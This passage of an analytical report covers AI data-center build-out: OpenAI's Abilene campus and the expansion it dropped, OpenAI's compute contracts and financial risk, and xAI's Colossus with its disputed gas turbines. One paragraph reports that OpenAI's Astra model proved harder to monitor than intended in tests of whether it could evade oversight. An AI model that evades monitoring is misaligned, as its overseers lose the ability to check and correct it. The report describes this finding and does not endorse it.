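OpenAI could also have used fewer chips for longer. Suppose that the run took three months on 100,000 GPUs. The same amount of computation on Building 1 alone would have taken about six:

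100,000 GPUs × 3 months = 50,000 GPUs × 6 months

With half the hardware, OpenAI would have released Astra some months later or trained a smaller model on time. It would also have had fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers, which may matter as much as the length of one training run.

Such a run needed little more than 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, since two buildings at Abilene provide 255,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI estimates the world's total at about 20 million at the end of 2025. But very few places had so many of the newest chips together, and most of those places belonged to OpenAI's competitors. Epoch AI now ranks Abilene third among AI data centers by server power, behind Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis and a campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Meta owns the fourth. OpenAI's other Stargate sites had no working capacity in April 2026.

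Microsoft was the most plausible alternative to Abilene. It owns about 27% of OpenAI, and before Abilene it had planned to build smaller facilities for OpenAI in Wisconsin and Georgia. Its Atlanta data center is fifth in Epoch AI's ranking. If Altman had not taken over Musk's place in Texas, OpenAI would probably have pressed Microsoft to build those facilities faster, but Microsoft was already debating internally how much to spend on such projects. OpenAI could probably have trained a model like Astra without Abilene, but probably not on as many chips by September 2026.

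This supports the weak claim, that hardware limits what developers can do without determining what they do. Abilene made a training run of this size possible for OpenAI in 2026. But the first two buildings were enough for both GPT-5.5 and a much stronger model within five months, so the difference between the models must come partly from how OpenAI trained each one.

### The expansion that OpenAI gave up

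From mid-2025, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI discussed expanding the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. On 23 September they announced an expansion at Abilene and five new Stargate sites, Fortune (2025) reported. Land clearing for two more buildings began on 2 November, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, although Oracle and OpenAI had not signed a lease for them.

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (6 March 2026) reported that the two companies had dropped their plan to expand the Abilene site. OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks earlier, according to The Information, and Oracle had planned to go ahead for a different AI customer before it also withdrew. By then Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and was trying to interest Meta in the space. Bloomberg's sources said Nvidia wanted to keep chips from its competitor AMD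 out of the new buildings (full text in Insurance Journal, 2026).

Microsoft took the site instead. On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's story, Crusoe announced that it would build two data center buildings for Microsoft next to OpenAI's eight, with a 900 MW power plant (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). The campus will reach 2.1 GW, slightly more than the companies had discussed for OpenAI.

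People close to the project gave different reasons for OpenAI's withdrawal. Bloomberg's sources blamed long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its needs. They also described strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe after winter weather damaged part of the cooling system and shut buildings down for days. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) summarises The Information's "real reason", which was that the expansion would not have power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said only that the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

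The wait for power explains OpenAI's choice to go elsewhere better than the age of the chips does. Oracle expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks at its next campus, in nearby Shackelford County, by about the end of 2026, while the first expansion building at Abilene should open in September 2027. OpenAI could get some of the newer chips about nine months sooner by going elsewhere. Tom's Hardware argues that OpenAI would have been paying for Blackwell chips that were out of date before the Abilene buildings opened, but a building that opens in 2027 can use whatever chips are on sale then, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft to fill the Abilene building with Rubin chips.

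Financing was probably a difficulty but not the whole cause. Oracle had borrowed heavily for Stargate, yet it was still willing to expand for another customer after OpenAI declined. Changing forecasts are compatible with all the other explanations, because a company that revises its needs every few months will find it hard to sign a long lease.

Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" on 9 March. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle said that two buildings were fully operational, that work on the rest was progressing, and that it had completed leasing for a separate 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. None of this contradicts Bloomberg, which had reported that the existing campus and the larger agreement were going ahead. Oracle did not mention the expansion lease, and Katti had already confirmed that OpenAI was putting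 the capacity elsewhere.

OpenAI announced the expansion but never committed to it, and dropped it within six months. Crusoe had more at stake because it was preparing land without a signed tenant, but strong demand from other companies kept that risk modest.

The change of tenant also left the world's planned supply of compute intact. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's two buildings will hold the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s by late 2027, more than all eight of OpenAI's buildings, while using 672 MW of server power instead of 824 MW. Microsoft's newer chips provide nearly 80% more computing power per megawatt. OpenAI's refusal did change who would control this capacity, and under the strong claim, control is one of the things that investment settles.

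### The four questions

Lancium chose the site by 2021, Crusoe and Oracle began the AI project in mid-2024, and OpenAI had its first full building 16 months later. Anyone who wanted to prevent a run of Astra's size in Abilene by stopping construction would have had to act in 2024 or early 2025. The city and county had a decision to make because the developers wanted tax breaks from them, but the benefits local officials cited were jobs and tax revenue. Crusoe promised 357 permanent jobs.

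Companies could withdraw cheaply before a lease was signed, but not afterwards. xAI left the original project and OpenAI left the expansion, with no reported penalty for either. Oracle has a 15-year lease on the existing campus, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*, so it will have to pay for the buildings long after the first chips have aged. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would need another customer for both the chips and the space.

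Such a customer would probably have to be another AI company, because Crusoe designed the halls for dense racks with liquid cooling, which few other businesses need on this scale. Within the AI industry, the site has moved easily from one prospective tenant to another. xAI considered it before OpenAI did, and Meta considered the expansion before Microsoft took it. A general slump in AI would hurt the owners much more than losing one tenant.

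OpenAI still had to decide how to divide the chips between training and serving customers, and how to train its models. Astra was the first model it trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than it wanted in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and calls the decline in monitorability serious. Neither Crusoe's buildings nor Oracle's lease required that result. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, even though the chips were already installed.

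## OpenAI's computing commitments to 2030

OpenAI plans to use about 21 GW of computing capacity across its sites and contracts, nearly all of it due after 2026. Abilene accounts for only 1.2 GW of that total. In November 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, Sam Altman wrote that the company was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion" over eight years. If these were commitments in the strict sense, OpenAI had fixed much of its course into the 2030s.

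### How the total changed

OpenAI, its partners and the press have put at least six totals on the build-out:

| Date | Total | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | 4 years | Stargate, shared with Oracle and SoftBank |
| Autumn 2025 | about $1 trillion | not stated | Deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for over 20 GW |
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | 8 years | Altman's figure for "commitments" |
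| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | Compute target given to investors |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | to 2030 | Figure in press reports |
| September 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Forecast for computing power and infrastructure |

OpenAI has used the word "commitment" loosely from the start. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was on a path to "securing" the $500 billion commitment it had announced in January, so the word covered money and sites it did not yet have. The total in The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* is capacity multiplied by about $50 billion per gigawatt, a rule of thumb from OpenAI's executives. The article quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who thought OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments." Sam Altman gave his own figure of about $1.4 trillion in a post on X, reproduced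 in Bort (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*, but did not list the contracts behind it.

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion partly reflects a shorter period. Spread evenly, Altman's $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over the five years to 2030 is $120 billion a year. The latest figure, $856 billion, is $171 billion a year over the same five years, close to Altman's rate. Because much of the capacity opens late in the decade, an even spread probably overstates what Altman expected OpenAI to spend by 2030, so the plan for those years may be larger now than it was in November 2025.

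The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, which the Financial Times described in September. As The Next Web's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) points out, the February target was for compute alone, while the July forecast also includes infrastructure, so part of the 43% increase may be a change of definition. A difference in definition probably also explains part of the gap between $750 billion and $856 billion, because both figures date from July.

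These totals are mostly forecasts of spending, which a company can revise at no cost. The best available count of signed contracts is *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, a small site that tracks such deals. It puts OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion in November 2026, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count uses the full stated value of each contract, even when that value is only a maximum, and some of the payments may fall after 2030.

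### Capacity that exists, and capacity on paper

In April 2026 Epoch AI surveyed seven Stargate sites in the United States:

| Site | Planned facility power in GW | Progress by April 2026 | Expected completion | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Partly running | 2026 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Roof going onto first building | Late 2028 | Oracle |
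| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Foundations | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations | Late 2028 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Steel frame and roofing | Late 2028 | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared | Unknown | SoftBank |

Together the sites would draw more than 9 GW and have computing power equivalent to about 18 million H100s, nearly as much as the world had at the end of 2025. The survey estimated running capacity at 0.6 GW, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI later halved that estimate. Abilene had probably reached 0.9 to 1.2 GW by November, with six to eight buildings in use.

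Since that survey, OpenAI has added three large projects. In August it signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) says it is leasing about 8 GW of server power there, with the first 0.8 GW due in 2028 and the rest by 2032. The 10 GW size given by Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, and other reports is the new generating capacity SB Energy plans to build. In November OpenAI signed a six-year contract with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD chips, for 457 MW in several data centers. ServerNews reports that the first of it should be available in the first half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028. The third project is a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, gives its price as $30 billion, or about $9 billion per gigawatt,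 which almost certainly excludes the chips.

The next table ranks the projects by how firm they are and lists each at its most advanced stage:

| Stage | Projects | Capacity in GW |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Most or all of Abilene | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Under construction | Any remainder of Abilene and the other six Stargate sites | about 8.4 |
| Signed lease or service contract | Pike County (8) and TensorWave (0.46) | about 8.5 |
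| Announced | Georgia | 3.2 |

The total of about 21 GW mixes two measures, because Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate sites include cooling but the Ohio figure leaves it out. Including cooling in Ohio would add a few gigawatts. The total also excludes the capacity that OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Amazon and others, under contracts that are more often stated in dollars than in gigawatts.

Oracle's contract has no row of its own because a separate row would probably count the same buildings twice. Oracle has agreed to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI in addition to Abilene, and its other four sites total 6.9 GW of facility power. At Shackelford, 1.4 GW of servers need about 2 GW in all. The same ratio gives about 4.8 GW of server power across the four sites, which is close to the contracted 4.5 GW.

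Agreements with chip suppliers overlap in the same way. Tunguz, a venture investor, describes a deal with AMD for 6 GW of chips, and the TensorWave contract is one way of carrying it out. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW of Nvidia chips through 2030. Many of the buildings that will house those chips are already in the table. The autumn 2025 total of over 20 GW may have counted some capacity twice, because it added deals with chip makers to deals with the cloud companies that buy from them.

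About 5% of the planned capacity was running in November 2026 and another 40% was under construction. More than half existed only in contracts and announcements.

### Who pays if OpenAI does not

The Oracle contract is the largest that OpenAI has signed. Early press accounts, such as *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, put it at $30 billion a year. Later reports doubled that to $60 billion a year, or $300 billion over five years starting in 2027. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, so a full year's payment would take 57% of it. OpenAI probably won't owe that much in the first year, because Oracle will still be building most of the capacity.

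Contracts of this kind often include take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for the agreed amount whether or not it uses all of it. If a company commits to buying $10 billion of computing power a year and then needs only half, it still owes the full $10 billion. Using the other half costs nothing extra, so the company has a reason to run anything on it that earns money.

OpenAI has not made a public filing of its contract terms, and the cancellation terms for most of its contracts are undisclosed. Its reported payments to Oracle look like a fixed obligation, but outsiders cannot check what it would cost OpenAI to end the contract early. Anthropic has published such terms because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft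 that Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the compute. Anthropic can leave those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

Even the strictest take-or-pay contract gives the supplier only a claim, which a customer that has run out of money cannot pay. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords and interest to its lenders. It could offer OpenAI easier terms or look for other customers, whom it would probably find while computing power is short. In EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), Bernstein's Mark Moerdler sees little near-term risk for the large cloud providers and more for companies that mainly rent out compute, which depend on expensive financing and would suffer if the shortage eased.

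Oracle has raised $40 billion on the strength of this contract. It sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter to August 2026 and raised another $20 billion in early November, half in shares and half in debt. The new notes pay between 7% and 8.5% interest, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. On $10 billion of debt, that is $700 million to $850 million a year. On 20 November Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need" to fulfil the contract. The statement, reproduced in Dina (2026), *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, adds that this includes financing from vendors and that any further talks with them are optional.

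"Fully funded" means only that Oracle has arranged the money to build. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 4.5 GW would cost about $225 billion, and the $40 billion that Oracle raised in 2026 would cover less than a fifth of that. Landlords pay for the buildings, and vendors and earlier borrowing pay for some of the rest. Oracle expects to generate more than $30 billion of free cash flow in the fiscal year that begins in June 2028, and to pay for its own growth from then on. It can hardly reach that target unless OpenAI pays its bills, and Oracle's shareholders and lenders bear the risk that OpenAI cannot.

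Oracle seems to want less of this risk in future. It said in September that the vast majority of the $26 billion it had added to its contract backlog in one quarter came with prepayment, customer-supplied hardware, or similar terms.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The parties divided the risk differently for the Ohio campus. OpenAI starts paying rent only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. SB Energy has to borrow before it can build, and OpenAI has no credit rating to reassure lenders, so Nvidia, which will supply nearly all the chips, agreed to guarantee part of the site's value.

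The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares the arrangement to a car lease in which a guarantor promises that the car will be worth a certain amount if the customer stops paying. If the guaranteed value were $80 billion, for example, and a new tenant's lease were worth $50 billion, Nvidia would owe the missing $30 billion. Its total payments cannot exceed $105 billion. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*, the guarantee applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses payments, and Nvidia may then take over the lease, ask for a new tenant or start a sale. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia may extend it to the rest.

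OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays under its guarantee of OpenAI's rent. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) observes that this promise is worth little, because it falls due only when OpenAI has just failed to pay its rent. Its more serious objection is that if OpenAI fails, demand for AI computing will probably be weak just when Nvidia needs a new tenant for a campus of several gigawatts in rural Ohio. Nvidia argues that many companies could use the campus, which is true in a strong market.

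The lease appears to give OpenAI a way out, since Nvidia's obligations end if OpenAI terminates it under its own terms. Nvidia's August filing did not include the cost of leaving or the guaranteed values, which would show how firm the commitment is. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia limited its own risk before signing by reducing the guarantee from the roughly $250 billion it had considered to under $120 billion, and then to $105 billion.

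### Deals that lapsed, and the November market fall

The Abilene expansion that OpenAI declined was one of several plans that fell through in 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the United Kingdom because of regulatory hurdles and high energy costs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026). TensorWave also lost a lease shortly before it signed with OpenAI. In August it had made a preliminary agreement for up to 650 MW at Fermi's Project Matador campus near Amarillo, Texas, with credit support from AMD. The two companies missed the deadline to complete the deal, and Fermi ended it.

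Fermi's next agreement was smaller but was backed by more money. An unnamed cloud company interested in 600 MW agreed to pay $200 million in advance, partly for the power connection, although it had not yet signed a lease. Under the definition used for these cases, that payment commits the customer more than TensorWave's preliminary lease committed either party.

On 5 November US stocks lost about $2.5 trillion because investors feared that the midterm results would slow the building of data centers. The next day OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would go ahead with its expansion and denied that it had scaled back its fundraising, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*.

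Other reports contradict her on the fundraising. OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to fill the round in December, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first part of the round on 6 November. Investors can hardly have negotiated the lower price in a single day, so their interest had probably weakened before the market fell.

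By 20 November, Oracle's shares had dropped to $101.17, nearly 13% below the $116 that investors had paid that month, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). At that price, Oracle would have to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum again.

The fall has not yet stopped construction at any of the sites in the table. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives expected cash losses of $45 billion for that year and $40 billion for 2027, so the March money should last into 2028. A disappointing funding round in late 2026 affects the contracts OpenAI can sign next more than the sites its partners are already building.

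### Does debt force OpenAI to keep training and selling?

Commitments on this scale might leave OpenAI no real choice about its models. Its July forecast for 2026 to 2030, in billions of dollars, shows why:

840 (revenue) − 856 (compute and infrastructure) − 262 (other costs) = −278

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports projections in which annual revenue grows from $36 billion to $350 billion. If total revenue came in 20% lower and costs stayed the same, the shortfall would rise from $278 billion to $446 billion. OpenAI therefore has to sell far more AI each year, which in a competitive market means releasing better models. If it holds a model back, it loses sales but still has to pay rent on its chips. At $60 billion a year, it would owe Oracle $5 billion a month.

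OpenAI's results show signs of this pressure. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before stock awards, while Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and lost far less. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), which takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI cut the prices of its newest models to win business customers.

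The large totals can also be read as options. OpenAI set a target of $600 billion in February, and by July its forecast was $856 billion. In the same year, it also dropped the Abilene expansion and paused the British project. Critics quoted by TechCentral.ie doubt the reliability of OpenAI's spending commitments because they are not binding. On this view, Altman's $1.4 trillion figure helped OpenAI get a place in suppliers' plans, and the company decides later how much to buy.

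Each reading is right for different years. OpenAI has little freedom over the sites under construction, because Oracle and SoftBank are spending money on them and will expect payment when they open, mostly by the end of 2028. It has much more freedom over Georgia and the later stages in Ohio. The forecasts have changed often, but they have risen since February, so OpenAI may not use that freedom to cut back.

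Debt also creates more pressure to sell than to train. A company that delays a training run can use the chips to serve customers instead, which may bring in more money in the short term while demand exceeds supply. But a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. The financial pressure is therefore strongest when the company decides whether to release a model, and it grows as competitors' models improve.

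In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). If safety was the real reason, OpenAI's need for cash did not determine whether it went public. But some experts gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI feared how investors would react to its losses, and the later trouble with its private funding round makes that plausible.

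### The four questions

OpenAI and its partners decided on most of this capacity between mid-2025 and August 2026. The Stargate sites should start operating between 2026 and 2028, and the Ohio campus between 2028 and 2032. The longest gap between decision and operation is about six years, longer than Epoch AI's estimate for a new chip factory.

The cost of withdrawing depends on the project, and for the largest contracts it is secret. OpenAI would probably owe Oracle a great deal for abandoning the 4.5 GW of capacity, but if OpenAI withdrew because it had run out of money, Oracle would bear most of the loss, and Nvidia would share the loss in Ohio.

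Other AI companies could use the sites. Microsoft, for example, took over the expansion at Abilene. But they could absorb one or two campuses more easily than 9 GW at once. If OpenAI failed because a competitor had taken its customers, that competitor would need more computing power and might want the buildings. Many of them could stand empty if OpenAI failed because customers wanted less AI than expected.

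As at Abilene, OpenAI can still choose what to train and release. It also has several years to decide which chips will go into the later buildings. Nvidia says the Ohio campus could take several generations of its chips over 20 years, at $150 billion to $200 billion per generation. Nvidia's guarantee does not oblige OpenAI to buy the second generation.

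## xAI's Colossus, built in 122 days

After Elon Musk's xAI left the Abilene project in 2024, it built its own data center, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. Crusoe needed 16 months to bring a similar amount of computing power into service at Abilene. Colossus is the strongest counterexample to the view that companies settle everything years ahead.

### How xAI saved a year

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that Colossus was running with 100,000 H100 chips and had taken 122 days from start to finish. Fortune (2024), which reproduced his post, reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June. Counting back 122 days gives early May, so Musk probably started counting before the choice of site became public. Kennedy toured the building and gave the same figures in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, but his tour was sponsored by Supermicro, which helped build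 the cluster.

xAI did not have to clear land or put up walls, because it moved into a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. It installed the chips in 19 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, so most of the 122 days must have gone on preparing the building, its cooling and its power. In another 92 days xAI doubled the cluster to around 200,000 chips, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. At that size it needed about 300 MW.

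By the same ratio, the first 100,000 chips needed about 150 MW, and xAI did not wait for the grid to supply it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute* attributes the company's speed in Memphis to mobile gas turbines and Tesla's Megapack batteries. It also cites a report that one of the Memphis facilities has run less consistently than conventionally built data centers.

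Abilene's first building, which has the equivalent of 127,000 H100s, is a fair comparison for the first stage of Colossus. xAI saved about a year by using an existing factory and mobile turbines.

### What others had already built

The chips also came from existing production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so xAI's first 100,000 were 5% to 10% of the year's output. Buyers typically waited tens of weeks for delivery. Since 122 days is only 17 weeks, xAI probably either ordered many of its chips before the 122 days began or got priority for delivery.

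TSMC had paid years earlier for the factory capacity to make Colossus's H100s, largely with other customers in mind. Building Colossus quickly could not change how many H100s TSMC made in 2024. AI chips were scarce, so other developers would have bought the ones xAI bought if it had not. But xAI decided that 100,000 of them would run together in one place under one owner, which matters for training a large model.

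Colossus therefore refutes the claim that commitments made years ahead fix the course of AI as far as data centers are concerned, but the claim still applies to the factories that supply them. A company can decide very late where to put its chips, but it can't get more than the fabs can make. Fast building can increase the compute in use when finished chips are waiting for powered buildings, as Microsoft's Satya Nadella feared in late 2025. It also gives a company less reason to commit early, because a developer that can build in four months can wait to see how much it needs. SoftBank lost $3.73 billion by securing too much power equipment in advance.

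### Whether the method works at a gigawatt

xAI used the method again for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI put at about 946 MW in September 2026 and ranked as the largest AI data center in operation. By then xAI belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which acquired it with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX told investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took only 91 days, against an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a new 100 MW site, as *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* reports.

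The 122-day and 91-day figures each cover only a first cluster, so they make the whole build look faster than it was. In May 2026, 24 months after xAI began work in Memphis, SpaceX put the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus 2 at about 1.0 GW. Crusoe, which began clearing land at Abilene the same month xAI started, had about 0.6 GW running by May 2026 and probably passed 1 GW between September and November. xAI's lead was therefore about four to six months at 1 GW, down from a year at the first 100,000 chips. The comparison is rough because the companies may measure power differently.

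| Input | First stage of Colossus, 2024 | At about 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | One vacant factory | Three existing buildings, 2.6 million square feet in all |
| Chips | 100,000 H100s | About 770,000 of several types |
| Electricity | Mobile turbines and batteries | Dozens of temporary turbines, 41 permanent ones and the grid |

The figures for buildings and chips come from Measured AI's report *xAI's Colossus Cluster* and cover all the sites in early 2026. Buildings seem to be the easiest input to find, since xAI found three large ones in the same area.

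Chips are harder to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that a site ten times the size of Colossus could need over a million, which would have taken at least half of TSMC's H100 output in 2024. Production has grown since, but other developers have also placed much larger orders. A buyer at this scale has to reserve future production instead of buying what is available.

Electricity has the same problem. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX disclosed nearly $3 billion of turbine purchases in its filing for a share sale, so it too has begun to order equipment in advance. The queue for large turbines runs into the 2030s, and smaller ones also take time to arrive. One determined company could assemble a gigawatt in two years, but there are not enough machines for several companies to do so at once. Epoch AI also accepts that companies can shorten lead times, but does not expect the reductions to be large enough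 to keep compute growth from slowing.

### The turbines and the people who live near them

xAI got its early electricity partly by running turbines without air permits. It began operating at Colossus in June 2024 with as many as 35 of them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that represents the civil rights organisation NAACP in the dispute. The SELC said they could emit more than 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Memphis already had poor air. IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* notes that an asthma charity had named it the country's "asthma capital" in 2024.

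In June 2025 the SELC gave xAI formal notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, and xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. Documents listed by Epoch AI date a permit for gas turbines at the site to July 2025, 13 months after the first turbines started. The SELC appealed against the permit. If xAI had waited that long for permission, it would have lost the year it saved, though it might have got a permit sooner by applying earlier.

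The dispute then moved to the power plant for Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 14 April 2026 the SELC and another legal group, Earthjustice, sued on the NAACP's behalf over 27 unpermitted turbines. Mississippi regulators had approved 41 permanent turbines in March, but that permit did not cover the temporary ones. By July xAI had installed 59 temporary turbines, about twice as many as it had acknowledged, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on regulators' emails. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

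Nicholas Mailloux, who studies air quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said roughly half the plant would emit as much nitrogen oxide as some of the country's 25 most polluting gas plants. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the full facility allegedly emits over 5,000 tons a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

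Chen (2026) reported on 1 November, in *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*, that a judge had refused to dismiss the case. The ruling does not settle whether xAI broke the law. Still, the dispute shows that xAI gained some of its speed by running the turbines first and arguing about permits later, while people nearby breathed the exhaust. Another developer could convert a factory without running turbines this way, but would have to wait for permits or for grid power.

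### Who uses the chips now

On 6 May 2026 SpaceX's AI subsidiary, now called SpaceXAI, announced it would give Anthropic access to Colossus. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes a site with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic took all of the site's capacity. Anthropic's Claude models compete directly with xAI's Grok. In February, Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*).

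The agreement soon extended to Colossus 2, and Google became a customer in June:

| Customer and terms | Chips | Monthly fee at full capacity | Earliest notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | not stated | about $3.1 billion | January and March 2027 |
| Google, June 2026 | about 110,000 | $920 million | After 31 December 2026 |

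*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings, which give Anthropic's terms. *SpaceX* (Robonomics) quotes the passage of SpaceX's filing that gives Google's terms. In June, Anthropic and Google had contracts for about 435,000 chips, or 56% of the 770,000 that Measured AI counts. Anthropic's share has grown since, and its extra $1.85 billion a month would cover about 220,000 more chips at Google's price.

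SpaceX now earns much of its money by renting out computing capacity. This business supplied most of its $7.6 billion in AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. One customer accounted for 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5 billion, which is equal to two-thirds of the AI revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

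Bloomberg's sources gave a technical reason for the first rental. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three sites together, but Colossus was more than ten miles from the other two, and its ageing network caused delays. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) adds that the site mixed several generations of chips. Chips in a large training run have to stay synchronized, so the slowest ones limit the speed of the whole run. The mix resulted partly from building quickly in stages with whatever Nvidia was selling at the time.

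xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3, so the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes too far in claiming that xAI could not train Grok there. Mixed chips are also less of a problem for serving a finished model, since different chips can answer different users. SpaceX could have used Colossus to serve Grok if Grok had had enough users, so weak demand must be part of the explanation for its deal with Anthropic. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX telling investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity". Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests that SpaceX also wanted to improve its accounts before it sold shares and to profit from its skill at building data centers.

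Anthropic, by contrast, had so many users that it was limiting their usage at busy hours, Alderson writes. With the new capacity, it removed those limits for Pro and Max subscribers and doubled the usage limits on its coding tool.

Owning the hardware has therefore not made SpaceX the leading AI developer. It owns the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking, yet Sriram describes SpaceX's AI software as overshadowed by that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The use of more than 220,000 chips passed to a competitor about two years after xAI started building, which counts against the strong claim's point about control. Access to hardware still mattered greatly to Anthropic, which agreed to pay billions for it.

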